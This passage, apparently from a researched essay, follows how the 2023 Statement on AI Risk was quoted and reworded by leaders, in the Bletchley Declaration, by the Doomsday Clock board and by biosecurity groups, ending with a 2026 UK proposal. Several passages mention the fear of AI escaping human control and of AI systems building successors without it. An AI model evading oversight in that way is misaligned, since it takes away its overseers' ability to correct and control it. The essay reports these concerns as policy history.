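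Two days after the statement's release, Biden told graduating Air Force cadets that some scientists feared AI could overtake human thinking. He said he had heard this from scientists he met in the Oval Office, so the remark isn't evidence that the statement influenced him.

The statement may have strengthened Sunak's interest in extreme risks, but it can't have started it. His government announced on 7 June, after the statement, that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety, but it had promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April. Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement came out. The UK government's account of that meeting, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), used the phrase "existential threats", and a forum post from that week, *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind,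 Anthropic CEOs* (2023), drew attention to it. One reader objected that the words weren't Sunak's own. Another was glad to see politicians look beyond climate change and "occasionally sprinkles of pandemics and nuclear war".

### The sentence in official speeches

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters on 12 June 2023 that scientists and experts had called AI an "existential threat" and had put it "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). He didn't name the statement, but he was almost certainly referring to it. He replaced "extinction" with "existential threat", left out pandemics and treated the risks as equally important, as many newspapers had two weeks before. He then turned to the subject of the briefing, online hatred and lies, and warned that generative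 AI "must not distract us" from the damage they were already doing.

A newspaper report changed the claim again. *UN chief warns AI threat on par with nuclear war* (Massoud, 2023) presented the comparison as Guterres's own warning, although he had attributed it to the scientists. The article quoted the statement only as far as "societal scale risks", leaving out pandemics and nuclear war, so its readers couldn't check whether the scientists had put AI on a par with nuclear war.

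Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more careful and read the statement word for word to the European Parliament in September (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She used it to argue for several policies, but most of them don't depend on it. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, two years before the statement. She also announced that AI start-ups could train their models on Europe's supercomputers, which does not obviously address a risk of extinction.

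Sunak quoted the statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) on 26 October, a week before the summit. His list of dangers began with AI making it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, followed by terrorism and crime. He mentioned losing control of AI last, as the "most unlikely but extreme" case, and read out the statement at that point. He then added that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, but said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

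The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) made Prime Minister Rishi Sunak sound much more alarmed than he was. The headline presented a quotation as Sunak's own warning, and it said the risks were on the same scale when the quotation had called them a shared priority.

Von der Leyen and Sunak had both just quoted the statement when they called for an international panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarizes climate science for governments. CAIS had left climate change out of its comparison, yet neither leader chose a model from arms control or public health. Their choice makes sense if they thought governments first needed to agree on the facts. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that Yoshua Bengio would chair the first report of this kind. Bengio was the second name on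 CAIS's list of signatories, but he was also one of the most cited scientists in the field, so governments might well have chosen him anyway.

### What 28 countries would sign

At the summit, held at Bletchley Park, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They recognized the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, but didn't mention extinction, pandemics or nuclear war. Sunak didn't mention these in his closing speech either, though he did speak of "losing control of AI completely".

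The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying other risks, such as disinformation. The declaration therefore presented biotechnology, the older danger closest to pandemics, as something AI might affect rather than something to compare AI with.

| Official text | Wording about the danger | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak, 30 May 2023 | "existential risk" | Pandemics and nuclear wars, as something people had read in reports |
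| Jean-Pierre, 30 May 2023 | Risks that the administration must mitigate | None |
| Guterres, 12 June 2023 | "existential threat" | Nuclear war, "on a par" |
| Von der Leyen, 13 September 2023 | "risk of extinction" | Both, word for word |
| Sunak, 26 October 2023 | "risk of extinction", then reassurance | Both, word for word |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None |

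A government that signs a declaration is tied to its wording more firmly than a leader who quotes a warning and can back away from it in the next line, as Sunak did. "Catastrophic" was easier to accept than "extinction" because it covers disasters that humanity survives. Six of the countries at Bletchley had nuclear weapons, and their diplomats may also have disliked a text that listed their arsenals among threats to the world. None seems to have said so publicly, and the drafters may simply have wanted to keep to AI.

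### The Doomsday Clock

If the statement worked as frame bridging, some people who already campaigned about nuclear weapons should have added AI to their concerns after May 2023. A natural place to look is the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whose Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock each January. Midnight on the clock stands for global catastrophe. Inverse (2024) points out that the board chooses a time to convey how worried its members are, rather than calculating it. Nobody can therefore work out how many seconds AI accounts for.

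In 2007, 16 years before the statement, the *Bulletin* widened its work to include climate change, biological security and "disruptive technologies" such as AI. By 2020, its editor was describing those technologies as a threat multiplier.

In January 2024, at its first setting since the statement, the board left the Doomsday Clock at 90 seconds to midnight, where it had been since January 2023. In *A moment of historic danger* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), the board acknowledged that some respected experts were worried about existential risks from AI but called the point "highly contested". In the press release, Starkey (2024) wrote that generative AI could corrupt public information and so make it harder to solve "the larger existential challenges", which on this account did not include AI itself.

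A year later the board moved the clock forward by one second. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025) lists AI, as a disruptive technology, with nuclear weapons, the climate crisis and biological threats. In its headline, the *Bulletin* said the world was the closest it had ever been to "human extinction". It applied the word "extinction" to all four dangers together, whereas CAIS had used it only for AI.

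In January 2026, the board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" among "apocalyptic dangers", alongside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. This is close to CAIS's grouping, but the board describes AI mainly by its effects on the other dangers. It says AI might help someone design a pathogen that people have no defense against. AI might also spread so much false information that societies could no longer deal with "urgent major threats like nuclear war, pandemics, and climate change", a list that includes both of CAIS's comparisons but has climate change in place of AI.

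The board asked governments to reduce the chance that someone will use AI to create biological threats. It also asked the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command and control. It made no recommendation about an AI that escapes human control on its own.

Giving AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war would not have meant giving it much priority in January 2026. The last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads was about to expire, and the board warned that the United States was rapidly losing the public health staff and systems it would need in a pandemic.

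### Nuclear and biosecurity groups

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which the broadcaster Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001, works on both nuclear and biological dangers. In October 2023, five months after the statement, it published *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, a report on how AI could make biological disasters more likely and how developers and governments could prevent that. It then set up an international forum for people who work on AI or biosecurity.

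This is weak evidence of bridging, because the organization had already published a study of AI in nuclear weapons systems in 2021. Jaime Yassif, who leads its biological program, previously ran biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, where people had grouped AI with pandemics for years and which later provided most of CAIS's money. ChatGPT is also a simpler explanation for the new work than the statement, since it gave biosecurity specialists an AI model they could question themselves.

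The timing is similar for Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who signed the statement. In June 2023, about a week after signing was made public, he and his colleagues published a study of whether chatbots could help students without scientific training learn about dangerous pathogens. They must have planned it before the statement came out. In July, Anthropic reported that it had spent about six months testing its models with biosecurity experts, so that work had also begun before the statement.

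The best example of a new alliance involves CAIS itself. In 2025 it published the *Virology Capabilities Test* with SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded. Virologists wrote questions about practical problems in their laboratories, and the researchers put them to AI models and to other virologists. OpenAI's o3 model outscored most of the human experts, even though each expert answered questions in their own specialty. People from the two fields shared authorship, methods and a concern, which is a much stronger connection than signing the same statement. But Esvelt's earlier work suggests that he signed the statement because he was already concerned, and the same donor had supported both organizations.

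These groups mostly study engineered pathogens. There is much less evidence that specialists in natural outbreaks treated AI as a danger, probably because an AI model might help someone build a virus but has no obvious role in an influenza strain jumping from birds to people.

### AI as a cause of the older dangers

CAIS counted AI as a separate danger, but over the next two years officials more often treated it as something that could make a pandemic or a nuclear war more likely.

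Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. An official who thinks of AI as a contributor to pandemic risk will attribute the extra one in a thousand to AI, and can reduce it by screening orders for synthetic DNA without limiting AI. That figure leaves out the chance that an AI kills people in some other way, which is what worried Krueger.

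Within five weeks, Guterres stopped putting AI on a par with nuclear war and emphasized the danger of combining it with nuclear weapons and other technologies. In July, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023) called the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons, biotechnology and other technologies "deeply alarming". He still mentioned the developers' warnings of "catastrophic and existential risks", and he asked governments to agree that humans must always keep control of nuclear weapons. Nukewatch's *Guterres warns humanity on ‘knife’s edge’ as AI raises nuclear war threat* reports his later warning that AI "multiplies the threat of nuclear war".

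President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order, but concern about biology continued under his administration, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for screening customers who order synthetic DNA. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and stressed its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons.

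In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries had said so together, though the United States, Britain and France had each committed to human control in 2022. In April 2023, a month before the Statement on AI Risk, members of Congress introduced a bill to prevent an AI from launching a nuclear weapon. One of them, Ted Lieu, later signed the statement.

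The understanding is narrow. It isn't a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems to verify compliance. It also allows an AI to advise the person who decides. The Doomsday Clock's board reports in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) that the head of US Strategic Command promised a human would always make the final decision but thought AI might become part of the systems that inform it. A commander with a few minutes to decide and only an AI's summary of the radar data may have little real choice.

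AI companies adopted the same way of thinking about biology. In late 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks that set thresholds for how much a model could help make a biological weapon, and called for stronger safeguards once a model might have crossed them. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). In November 2026, the company judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

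The evidence that AI gives beginners much practical help is weaker than these precautions might suggest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, with or without AI models from mid-2025. The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the set, but few in either group did, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The result also doesn't contradict the *Virology Capabilities Test*, because a model can answer questions correctly without improving a beginner's manual skill. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the newest ones.

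Officials probably found this view of AI easier to act on. Health agencies already worked on pathogens and defense ministries on launch decisions, so each could add AI to its existing work, whereas no ministry was responsible for preventing extinction by a machine. Researchers can also run a trial to measure whether AI helps a novice in a laboratory, but not whether it will take over the world.

### The Manchester Compact

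By late 2026 the British government was again describing AI as a danger in its own right. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build their successors without human control (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He proposed four guardrails: people should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

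Burnham's office did not mention pandemics, nuclear war or extinction in its account. The last guardrail could cover someone who uses AI to make a weapon, but the main concern is AI that improves itself. Burnham also cited a recent attack on the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. He said the speed of the attack suggested that AI tools had made it possible.

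He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and planned to speak to Altman within days. Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies in the week before the statement came out.
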